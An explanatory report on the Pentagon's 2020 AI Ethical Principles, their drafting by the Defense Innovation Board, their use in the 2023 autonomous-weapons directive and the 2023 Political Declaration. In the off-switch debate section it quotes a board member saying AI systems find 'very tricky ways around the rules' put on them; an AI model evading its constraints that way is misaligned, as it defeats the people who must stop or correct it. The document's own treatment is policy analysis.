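# The Pentagon's 2020 AI Ethical Principles and the autonomy policy built on them

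## Where did the five principles come from, and what do they say?

The AI Ethical Principles are five commitments on how the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) develops and uses artificial intelligence. They say the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles in a memorandum of 21 February 2020, and DoD announced them three days later in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. According to the announcement, they apply to both combat and non-combat functions, and so to personnel software as well as weapons. The wording came, with changes, from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside technologists and scholars that advises the Secretary. In 2023 DoD wrote the principles into its rules for autonomous weapons,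 and the United States offered similar commitments to other governments in a Political Declaration.

### The request, and the rules already in force

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to identify people and objects in drone video. After Google announced in March 2018 that it was a contractor on the project, more than 4,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest and a dozen quit. In early June Google said it would stop work on Maven when its contract expired, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (2018). The Board's executive director told a meeting that the Board had begun work on guidance for military AI in July, on the orders of Jim Mattis, then Secretary of Defense (ExecutiveGov, 2018).

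The arms control scholar Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, connected the two events. In Klare's reading, DoD's leaders knew they would need Silicon Valley's engineers and feared another refusal, while also facing a public campaign for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. This is an outsider's view of their motives, but it fits the other evidence. Government Executive (2019) reported that officials meant the principles partly to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's lead office for AI. In February 2020 he told reporters that if such principles had been in place when Maven launched, "maybe we would have had a different outcome" (news report archived by CIMPLE, 2020). The Defense Innovation Board also had a more formal reason. The supporting document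 to its *AI Principles* tied the work to a 2019 defence law in which Congress told the official in charge of military AI to develop ethical policies for it.

The law of war, the body of treaties and customary rules on armed conflict, applied to any weapon that used AI even before the Pentagon adopted its principles. This law imposes duties on people, so it doesn't require a weapon to determine whether its target is lawful. The person using the weapon must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The Defense Innovation Board quoted DoD's manual on the precautions this may involve, such as monitoring an autonomous weapon or building it to deactivate after a certain time.

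DoD also had a policy for weapons, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It counted a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. The directive did not ban such weapons, but it required designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it required extra approval from senior officials for certain weapons. Because the definition covers weapons that select and engage targets after the operator's last input, Government Executive overstated the policy when it described it as a human veto over any action an autonomous system might take in combat.

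The word "appropriate" was a deliberate choice. US diplomats defended it at arms control talks in 2016, in a statement the Board later quoted at length. They expected some people to find the word vague, but argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, because the right level depends on factors such as what the weapon does and how near civilians are.

The directive left many uses of AI uncovered, because autonomy and AI are different things. Niewood (2019), in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, pointed out that many air-to-air missiles already find their own aimpoint after launch. The Defense Innovation Board gave the example of Seek Spinner, an anti-radar drone that DoD cancelled in 1989. The drone had no AI but would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive. Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship that hunts submarines, can carry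 AI but is unarmed, so it needs no senior approval. The directive also did not cover AI that sorts intelligence or ranks officers for promotion.

### Fifteen months, and an argument about an off switch

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board. Its members and staff held expert roundtables at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They also held public sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but not at Harvard, because a government shutdown prevented publication of the legal notice. The short version of the Board's *AI Principles* reports that more than 100 experts contributed and the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. Participants included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI), an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross and a campaigner from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, though the Board noted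 that they did not necessarily endorse the result. More than 20 senior officers and officials scrutinized the draft, and the Board tested it in a tabletop exercise and a classified session. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reported that the number of principles fell from 25 to five during drafting.

The Defense Innovation Board's members voted in public at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record one dispute, over the "off switch question". Seven members took part, and a bad connection made the discussion harder. Danny Hillis, a computer theorist who had dialled in, began by saying that AI systems develop behaviour their designers cannot easily predict, and that he had watched them find "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them".

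According to Breaking Defense, the draft said AI systems should have the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed unintended behaviour. The members changed this to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". Milo Medin, a Google vice-president, said the draft already allowed a person to do this, but that Hillis wanted the word "human" included. Because the revised wording also says "or automated", a system that only a machine can stop still complies.

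The argument against requiring human intervention was speed. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the discussion seemed to focus on whether systems would have to run slowly enough for people to step in, which would often defeat their purpose. Medin also pointed out that the safeguard could be simple, like the gear in old fighter planes that stopped the machine gun whenever a propeller blade was in the way. The Defense Innovation Board gave another reason in a footnote, which said that DoD might already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. The vote then passed unanimously.

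The Board issued 12 advisory recommendations with the principles. It asked DoD to make the principles official policy and to set up a steering committee under the Deputy Secretary. It wanted the JAIC to sort military uses of AI by risk, so that mature, low-risk tools could move ahead quickly while others got more scrutiny. It also wanted the JAIC to check whether the department was following the principles. The remaining recommendations dealt mostly with research, training and testing.

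### What each principle asks for

Board members said they meant to cover only the questions that existing rules left open, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). Their principles are therefore narrower than a full code of military ethics, and each addresses a problem they thought AI made harder.

The "Responsible" principle keeps people answerable for AI systems. The Defense Innovation Board argued that it is hard to tell when a system is failing if part of it has learned its behaviour from data, and that investigators usually look for the responsible person only after an accident. It therefore said DoD should decide beforehand who answers for design, purchase and testing, and who answers for use in battle. The Board compared a commander's decision to order her troops to use an AI system with informed consent, because she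 can answer for that decision only if she had the training and information to understand how the system behaves. After the fighting, individuals are accountable under military justice, and the United States itself is accountable under international law.

The second principle, "equitable", needed the most explaining. AI researchers usually speak of fairness, but the Defense Innovation Board avoided the word because DoD wants its fights to be unfair. VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* reported that Board member Michael McQuade said at the meeting that in many cases the department "should not be fair". A military force means to harm enemies and spare civilians, so a targeting system has to treat the two differently. The Board called such a system "appropriately biased" and objected only to unintended bias. Its main military example was promotion,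 where a model that learns from past personnel records may repeat old prejudices and hold back the people it was supposed to help find. Klare read the principle as a reply to worries about biased target identification, but the Board expected it to apply more outside combat than in it.

"Traceable" means that people can find out how a system came to behave as it does. The Board wanted records of where training data came from and what its collectors had assumed, along with logs of who used a system and for what purpose. The logs would help people notice when a system was being used for something it wasn't designed to do. The Board recognized that a small device at the front line, with tight limits on weight and power, may be unable to store the data for a review after the mission.

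The "reliable" principle requires a system to have a defined domain of use and to be tested within that domain for as long as it is in service. DoD has tested hardware for decades, but the Board considered the traditional methods insufficient for systems that keep learning. If a unit in the field feeds new data into a model, the result is in effect a new model, and errors can accumulate unless the data is checked automatically. The system may also make strange mistakes that a small child would not, and the Board cited image classifiers that confuse a turtle with a rifle.

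The "governable" principle is about stopping a system that goes wrong. The Board had in mind a "flash war", in which the automated systems of two adversaries set each other off before anyone can intervene. It suggested adapting the stock market's practice of halting trading when prices cross set thresholds. Military versions might cap the force that a system may use, or keep AI cyber systems separate from one another. Klare noted that the Arms Control Association had asked for a more specific requirement, that autonomous systems deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators. The Board's wording applies to unintended behaviour, so a lost link alone would not trigger it.

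### What DoD changed

DoD kept the five headings and rewrote the sentences under them. Shanahan put most of the differences down to lawyers fitting the language to the department, and said that "the spirit and intent" had survived, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. The main differences are these:

| Principle | Board, October 2019 | DoD, February 2020 |
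|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" use judgment and answer for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" use "judgment and care" and answer for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | "Avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons", in combat or non-combat systems | "Minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
| Traceable | An engineering discipline advanced enough for "technical experts" to understand the systems | Development and deployment that let "relevant personnel" understand them |
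| Reliable | A "well-defined domain of use"; "safety, security, and robustness" that DoD has "tested and assured" | "Well-defined uses"; "safety, security, and effectiveness" that are "subject to testing and assurance" |
| Governable | Avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated" shutdown on "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Avoid "unintended consequences"; an "ability to disengage or deactivate" on "unintended behavior" |

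One change makes all five firmer. Where the Board wrote "should", DoD wrote "will".

Dropping "outcomes" has the opposite effect. The Defense Innovation Board's sentence held people responsible for what an AI system brings about, however carefully they built and used it. DoD's version holds personnel responsible for their own conduct, and the added word "care" suggests a test of whether they were careful enough. People can still be responsible for a bad result under the law of war, but that responsibility no longer follows from the principle. Changing "human beings" to "DoD personnel" also excludes contractors. The Board had been particularly worried about them because the government indemnifies some suppliers against harm to third parties, which may encourage them to take more risk.

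The edited "equitable" principle uses the word "minimize", which allows for some remaining bias and is probably realistic. It also drops the reference to harm, so it covers any unintended bias, including the kind that only wastes money. But it no longer mentions the people a biased system might hurt, and protecting them was the Board's reason for the principle.

Shanahan argued that DoD's version of "traceable" went further than the Board's, because "relevant personnel" includes more people than "technical experts". This is fair, provided that DoD counts operators and commanders as relevant. DoD kept the Board's requirement for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation almost word for word. It also applied the obligation to each capability instead of the state of a whole engineering field, which makes it easier for an auditor to check.

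In the "reliable" principle, "effectiveness" means something different from "robustness". A target recogniser can be effective on the test range and still fail when an enemy paints misleading patterns on a truck. "Uses" is also narrower than "domain of use", which naturally includes both a system's purpose and the conditions in which it works.

DoD dropped the Board's compromise on the off switch by removing "human or automated". This cut both the word "human", which Hillis had fought for, and the explicit mention of automatic shutdown. The adopted principle is very close to the draft that the members had amended in October. It requires some way to stop a misbehaving system and lets DoD decide who or what stops it. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, took the principle to mean that human operators must have this ability, but the text does not require that. DoD also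 removed "escalatory". This did not narrow the principle's scope, since an escalating system still counts as one that shows unintended behaviour, but it did remove the reference to the danger that, by Klare's earlier account, most concerned arms control specialists.

### The first reactions

Critics first objected that the principles were vague. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare and had taken part in the Board's roundtables, called them "a bit of an ethics-washing project" in an Associated Press story published by Fortune as *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). She said the word "appropriate" was open to a lot of interpretations. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) made the same complaint and found little detail on how the principles would apply on the battlefield.

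The Board relied on the diplomats' 2016 statement for its answer and described the directive's wording as "a standard to continue using". That answer is a convincing argument against a single rule for every weapon, but it doesn't help an engineer decide how much human judgment a particular weapon needs. The Board's proposal to sort AI uses by risk would have helped somewhat, but it was a recommendation, not part of the five principles.

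The Defense Innovation Board also did not decide whether an algorithm may ever decide to kill, which was the central question for those who wanted a ban. It left the 2012 directive's position unchanged. McQuade told reporters that the Board focused as much on non-combat systems as on combat ones. Breaking Defense concluded that the scheme could conceivably permit a "killer robot", so long as the people who designed and commanded it answered for what it did. The Board wrote that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

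The Board's membership also gives grounds for suspicion. A former head of Google led the drafting after Google staff had refused military work, and a serving Google executive was also a member. The Board could cite its broad consultation, but the campaigners it consulted had no vote. The record does not support the suspicion on the off switch, at least. The member who pressed hardest for human control came from the technology industry, and DoD dropped his wording during its internal review.

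The five principles were weakest on enforcement, since they contain no penalty and no approval step. DoD made the JAIC responsible for coordinating their implementation, and Shanahan promised procurement guidance, technical safeguards and training. He had also hired an ethicist. On the day of the announcement, he said that writing the principles "was the easy part" and that the hard part was understanding where to apply them. Klare judged that by May 2020 that work had barely begun, while the purchase of AI-enabled weapons seemed to be advancing at top speed.

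## How did the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 use the principles?

For nearly three years after Esper's memorandum, DoD had one policy for AI and another for autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, noted in his line-by-line commentary, *NOTEWORTHY*, that it was unclear how the two related. DoD settled this in its revision of 25 January 2023, which copied the five principles into Directive 3000.09 and made consistency with them one of the things senior officials check before approving certain autonomous weapons.

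### The tenets and the Pathway

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, reaffirmed the principles in a Department of Defense (2021) memorandum of 26 May. She also set out how the department would put them into practice, an effort DoD calls Responsible AI, under six "foundational tenets":

- **RAI Governance:** oversight and accountability across DoD and within each component (the services, agencies and commands).
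- **Warfighter Trust:** training, and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring and feedback from users.
- **AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle:** tools and guidance for managing risk while DoD develops, buys and uses a system.
- **Requirements Validation:** putting Responsible AI into the formal requirements that new systems must meet.
- **Responsible AI Ecosystem:** cooperation with universities, industry and allies, and work on global norms.
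- **AI Workforce:** recruiting, training and keeping people who understand Responsible AI.

These are tasks for an organisation. None of them adds a property that an AI system must have, so an engineer could not test a weapon against them.

Hicks gave a working council 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish a detailed plan. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway came out in June 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. The Pathway has 64 lines of effort, organised by tenet. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office replaced the JAIC in 2022, provides policy and guidance, while DoD components do most of the implementing and find the staff and resources for it.

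The weapons directive was due for renewal because DoD must update, reissue or cancel its directives every ten years. Before the revision, Kahn argued in *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* that the new text should "directly reference these ethical principles", especially in its guidelines for testing and for training operators. Kahn also wanted the text to explain what part DoD's new AI offices would play in reviews. DoD did most of this, but the principles don't appear in the directive's section on testing or in its paragraphs on training.

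### Where the principles appear

Paragraph 1.2.f of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists all five principles and requires any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them and with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The principles had covered combat from the start, so the revision did not extend them to weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that autonomous weapons with AI would need to follow the principles "like any system that uses artificial intelligence".

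The more practical additions are in paragraphs 2.3.d and 2.8, which require the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the CDAO to write "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. The CDAO must also issue guidance on how developers can demonstrate that an AI system adheres to the principles. Engineers need specific requirements, such as a maximum error rate for a target recogniser in both snow and sand, because they can't test a system against an instruction to "minimize unintended bias". However, DoD set no deadline for writing these requirements and included none of them in the directive.

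The principles also appear in both checklists for senior review. Before development, paragraph 4.1.c(6) has reviewers verify that "plans are in place to ensure consistency" with the principles and the Pathway. Before fielding, paragraph 4.1.d(6) has them verify that the deployment and use of the AI "will be consistent" with both.

That second check is weaker than others on the same list because it requires only a forecast that the principles will be followed. To show that a weapon allows for human judgment, its developer must already have demonstrated the relevant capabilities, and cybersecurity measures must already be in place. Relying on a forecast is partly unavoidable, because nobody can inspect how troops will use a weapon before they have it, but DoD could have asked for test results on the parts of the principles that concern design.

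Both checks apply only to weapons with AI. An autonomous drone without AI, such as Seek Spinner, would need senior review, but the reviewers would not have to consider the principles. Semi-autonomous weapons that use AI are probably a more frequent concern. They must be consistent with the principles, but they skip senior review, so the top officials never check whether they comply.

### What was already there

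Most of the engineering clauses that resemble the principles predate them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already required human judgment, realistic testing, legal review and a way for operators to switch functions off, though it did not mention AI or bias.

| Principle | Closest clauses in the 2023 directive | What the 2012 directive had |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders and operators use weapons with "appropriate care" and under the law of war; the services certify operators' training | The same duties |
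| Equitable | Nothing specific to bias; reviewers check that the design "accounts for risks to non-targets" | A general aim of minimising unintended engagements |
| Traceable | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain | "Traceable feedback on system status" for operators |
| Reliable | Realistic testing, retesting after changes, tests of AI robustness, monitoring in service | Realistic testing and retesting after changes |
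| Governable | Procedures for operators to deactivate functions; limits on time and area; rapid reprogramming | Deactivation procedures and a limit on time |

The "traceable" principle made the clearest difference. In the 2012 directive, the word described what an operator sees on a screen. The 2023 clause on auditing and explanation applies to the technology and its data, and Scharre connected it to the AI Ethical Principles and to the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. The clause goes a little further than the principle, which does not require technology to be explainable. But DoD requires only "appropriate" design features, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause.

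The new tests for AI resemble the "reliable" principle, but that doesn't prove the principle caused them. Scharre attributed them to what DoD had learned over the decade about testing AI and cyber systems. DoD also softened the general standard. The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 revision required them to "provide sufficient confidence" of this.

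The directive is more specific than the "governable" principle about who can stop a weapon, because it requires clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate the weapon's functions. These procedures do not guarantee that an operator can recall a munition after launch, and DoD does not require every autonomous weapon to allow this. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator. The 2012 version of this requirement included only a time limit. Scharre took the addition of a geographic limit to mean that DoD cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space.

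The directive has no real counterpart to the "equitable" principle, and never mentions bias outside paragraph 1.2.f. The check on risks to non-targets would catch some bias, for instance if a recogniser trained on desert images mistook farm machinery for armoured vehicles in a wetter country. It could miss bias that affects one group more than others. If a system misidentified vehicles common in one community, its average error rate might still look acceptable, and the directive does not require testers to break that rate down by the people affected. The Defense Innovation Board had expected this principle to matter mostly outside combat, which may explain why DoD built so little on it in the directive.

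### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval unless it fits an exemption. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Vice Chairman must approve it. Laboratory work and field experiments before formal development need neither approval. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still at that stage in early 2023.

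The 2012 directive had the same two stages, but Scharre noted that programme staff did not know how to start the process or who could tell them whether they needed it. Since 2023 they have sent requests to the Under Secretary for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises programmes and, in Horowitz's words, helps to "put the paper package together" for the senior officials, who still make the decision. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, testing and legal offices, the CDAO and the Joint Staff.

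Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, if they target only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment.

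"Operator-supervised" means that an operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

DoD widened these exemptions in the same revision that brought in the principles. A supervised defensive weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it protects, who might have shut it down by hand if they were nearby. The revision also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval and fire it at enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, though it could not target people.

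DoD tightened the process elsewhere. Programmes must document why a weapon is exempt, which Scharre compared to adding a checkbox to the purchasing process. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

### A drone that hunts one model of tank

Suppose DoD wants a drone that flies to an area of 100 square kilometres, searches it for two hours with an AI target recogniser and attacks any tank it finds of a particular model. The commander chooses the area, the search time and the tank model, but nobody approves the individual strikes.

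The drone is autonomous under the 2023 directive because it chooses which tanks to attack. Under the 2012 directive, the developer could have argued that it was semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and this commander has arguably selected every tank of that model. The 2012 directive did not define the phrase. The 2023 glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete set, such as one particular formation of tanks, and a type of target does not qualify. Scharre considered this definition the most significant clarification in the directive.

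The boundary is less clear when a real formation moves. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published while DoD was under orders to update the directive again, described a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is uncertain whether the swarm may search for them one by one. The drone in the earlier example doesn't raise this problem, because the commander never picked out a formation.

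No exemption covers the drone either. It selects its own targets, uses lethal force, and searches for tanks instead of defending a base or a vehicle. Adding an operator with a video link and an abort button would not exempt it, because supervised weapons are exempt only when used for that kind of defense.

Before development, the reviewers would check the design and plans to verify that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment when they plan and launch an attack, presumably by choosing the area, time and target. The drone would have to stay within those limits. Its design would also have to account for risks to non-targets, which might include a captured tank of the same model with friendly troops inside. The reviewers would also look for safeguards against failure and tampering, a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review.

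Because the drone uses AI, its developer would also need plans for keeping it consistent with the principles. Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify what these plans must contain. The developer might commit to recording where the training images came from, for "traceable", and to checking whether the images leave out any terrain or vehicles, for "equitable".

Before the drone could be fielded, testers would have to assess it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators would need training, a readable interface and clear procedures for deactivating the drone. It would also need monitoring to detect changes that could cause failures, such as new enemy camouflage. Lawyers would have to complete the full legal review, and the reviewers would verify that troops will use the AI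 consistently with the principles.

If the three officials were satisfied, DoD could field the drone even though no person approves each strike. If DoD later wanted the drone to attack trucks too, it would probably have to go through both reviews again because its targets had changed.

### Objections and replies

In February 2023 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. They wanted a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows DoD to develop both kinds if they pass review.

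Horowitz did not dispute this. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that the revision was "not a major policy change". Garamone (2023) also wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article for DoD's news service, that the directive's core was unchanged. So the two sides mostly agreed on what the directive does, but Human Rights Watch judged it against a treaty that dozens of states wanted, while Horowitz defended it as a process for deciding which weapons DoD should build.

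The 2012 version of the directive had been misunderstood. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalled that Human Rights Watch had described it as a moratorium and that some DoD leaders had treated it as a barrier to autonomous systems. The revision's clearer process removes that barrier, which is why Klare told Breaking Defense that the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light".

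Human Rights Watch's objection to the waiver is stronger. The Deputy Secretary can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and DoD made this easier in 2023. The 2012 directive let the three reviewers jointly request a waiver, which could not cover the legal review. Now any one of four officials can request it, and the directive no longer excludes legal review from the waiver.

The waiver provision does not cover paragraph 2.9.c, which requires the services to carry out legal reviews, or paragraph 1.2.f, which requires consistency with the principles. In an emergency, then, the duty to follow the principles would remain, but the senior officials would not have to check that it was met.

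The directive's scope is limited too. It binds only DoD, and Human Rights Watch pointed out that it doesn't cover law enforcement, border control or the CIA, which has used armed drones. DoD couldn't have extended its own directive to other agencies, and the two groups asked for national law instead. But DoD chose to exclude autonomous cyber capabilities, which the Defense Innovation Board had worried about when it described a flash war.

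The critics also objected to changes in wording, with mixed success. Human Rights Watch and Scharre both read "sufficient confidence" as weaker than "ensure". The new phrase is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough. Human Rights Watch also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out indirect harm to civilians. The definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, and an unnamed DoD official said the change was meant to broaden the term. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argued that replacing "human operator" with "operator" changed what counts as an autonomous weapon. That objection is weak, because DoD defines an operator as "a person".

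DoD's weakest answer to critics was on whether the review had ever been used. In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it. At a January 2023 briefing for civil society groups, an official declined to comment on individual systems. That October, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was still not discussing the matter after months of questions. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether reviewers had ever checked a real weapon against the principles.

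## How does the Political Declaration carry the principles to other states?

On 16 February 2023, three weeks after DoD reissued Directive 3000.09, the US State Department offered other governments a set of commitments in similar language, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins launched it in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to TribLive, she hoped it could be "a focal point for international cooperation". In November 2023 the United States released a shorter version, which other states endorsed.

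### What a state agrees to

The Declaration is a political promise with no legal force. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explained that it neither changes endorsing states' legal obligations nor adds new ones. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the text. The law of war still binds every endorsing state. If a state ignores the rest of the Declaration, other governments can complain, but they have no legal claim against it.

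The November version, as posted on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists ten measures (A to J) that states "should" take, followed by six commitments that endorsers "will" carry out. Endorsers will implement the measures, make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. They will also support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add to them, and promote them to other countries. The text sets no deadline, provides for no inspections and doesn't define "appropriate information", so each state judges its own compliance.

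Like DoD's principles, the measures cover much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks listed payroll, recruitment, intelligence and tools that help commanders make decisions.

### The principles inside the measures

All five principles have a counterpart in the Declaration:

| Principle | DoD, February 2020 | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Judgment and care" in "development, deployment, and use" | Measure E: "appropriate care in the development, deployment, and use" |
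| Equitable | "Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | Measure D: "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "Relevant personnel" understand the technology; "transparent and auditable" methods and data | Measure F: methods and data "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
| Reliable | "Well-defined uses"; "testing and assurance" | Measures H and I: "explicit, well-defined uses"; "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" across "entire life-cycles" |
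| Governable | An "ability to disengage or deactivate" | Measure J: "appropriate safeguards", "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" |

Steene and Jenks confirmed that measure D is based on the "equitable" principle and described it as very similar to one of NATO's principles. For the other measures, the evidence of a link is the shared wording, which is too close to be a coincidence.

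The "Responsible" principle is weaker in the Declaration. Measure E calls for personnel to take care, but no measure states that they remain answerable for the system. Only the opening paragraph covers accountability, calling for accountable use of AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Measure G partly compensates by requiring training, so that users understand a system's limits and don't simply accept its recommendations. The Defense Innovation Board had tied a commander's responsibility to training in the same way.

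Measure F provides for audits only by a state's own defence staff. Steene and Jenks wrote that it does not require a state to let anyone outside its defence establishment inspect a system. One endorsing state therefore cannot use it to check another's systems.

The Declaration is more demanding on reliability than DoD's principle. Under measure I, states should use monitoring or similar processes to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning after deployment. The Board had worried about this problem in 2019, but DoD's one-sentence principle doesn't mention it.

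Measure J is weaker than DoD's "governable" principle, which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system. The Declaration gives this ability only as an example of a safeguard, so a state could choose another. The safeguard also doesn't have to involve a person. Steene and Jenks gave the example of a space rocket that monitors itself and self-destructs, because it can react faster than people on the ground. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) described the measure as including, if necessary, a kill switch for humans to use, but neither the Declaration nor DoD's principle specifies who or what must deactivate the system.

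Measure C, which comes from Directive 3000.09, calls for senior officials to oversee AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks gave the directive's senior reviews as an example. The measure is broader than those reviews because it isn't limited to weapons. It is also looser because each state decides which uses are high-consequence and when officials review them.

Under Measure B, states should take steps "such as legal reviews" to keep military AI within international law. The five principles contain no such duty. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons, but the practice is older than the directive, and Steene and Jenks traced Measure B to DoD's general law-of-war programme. Under the measure, states should also consider using AI to protect civilians more than the law requires, which goes beyond both the principles and the directive. The promise to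 endorse the measures publicly is also new and makes sense only in an agreement between governments.

### What disappeared between February and November

Under one of the February version's 12 points, states would keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a cardinal proposal, and DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* put it in the headline. The November version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

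Steene and Jenks reviewed the final text paragraph by paragraph but did not discuss the cut, and the US government does not appear to have explained it publicly. One possible reason is that very few of the endorsing states have nuclear weapons, so the clause would be irrelevant to most of them. That wouldn't explain why the United States gave up a chance to get the nuclear-armed endorsers on record.

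A second deletion got less attention but matters more for autonomous weapons. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*, the February version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central standard of Directive 3000.09. The November text omits the phrase. Measure G refers to "context-informed judgments" only as something training should prepare people to make. Unlike the directive, it doesn't call for weapons designed to leave room for such judgments. So the United States kept this standard for its own weapons but did not ask other endorsers to adopt it.

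### Who endorsed it, and what they did together

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsers on 1 November 2023. Steene and Jenks counted 32 states and Lawfare counted 31, perhaps because one figure includes the United States. The U.S. State Department's early list (2023) included Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, but also Liberia, Libya and San Marino. The total had reached 54 by March 2024, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024).

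Several of the countries whose military AI matters most did not endorse the Political Declaration. TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* named China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. China had still not endorsed it by September 2024 (Carnegie Council, 2024), although it had endorsed the outcome document of the 2023 REAIM summit.

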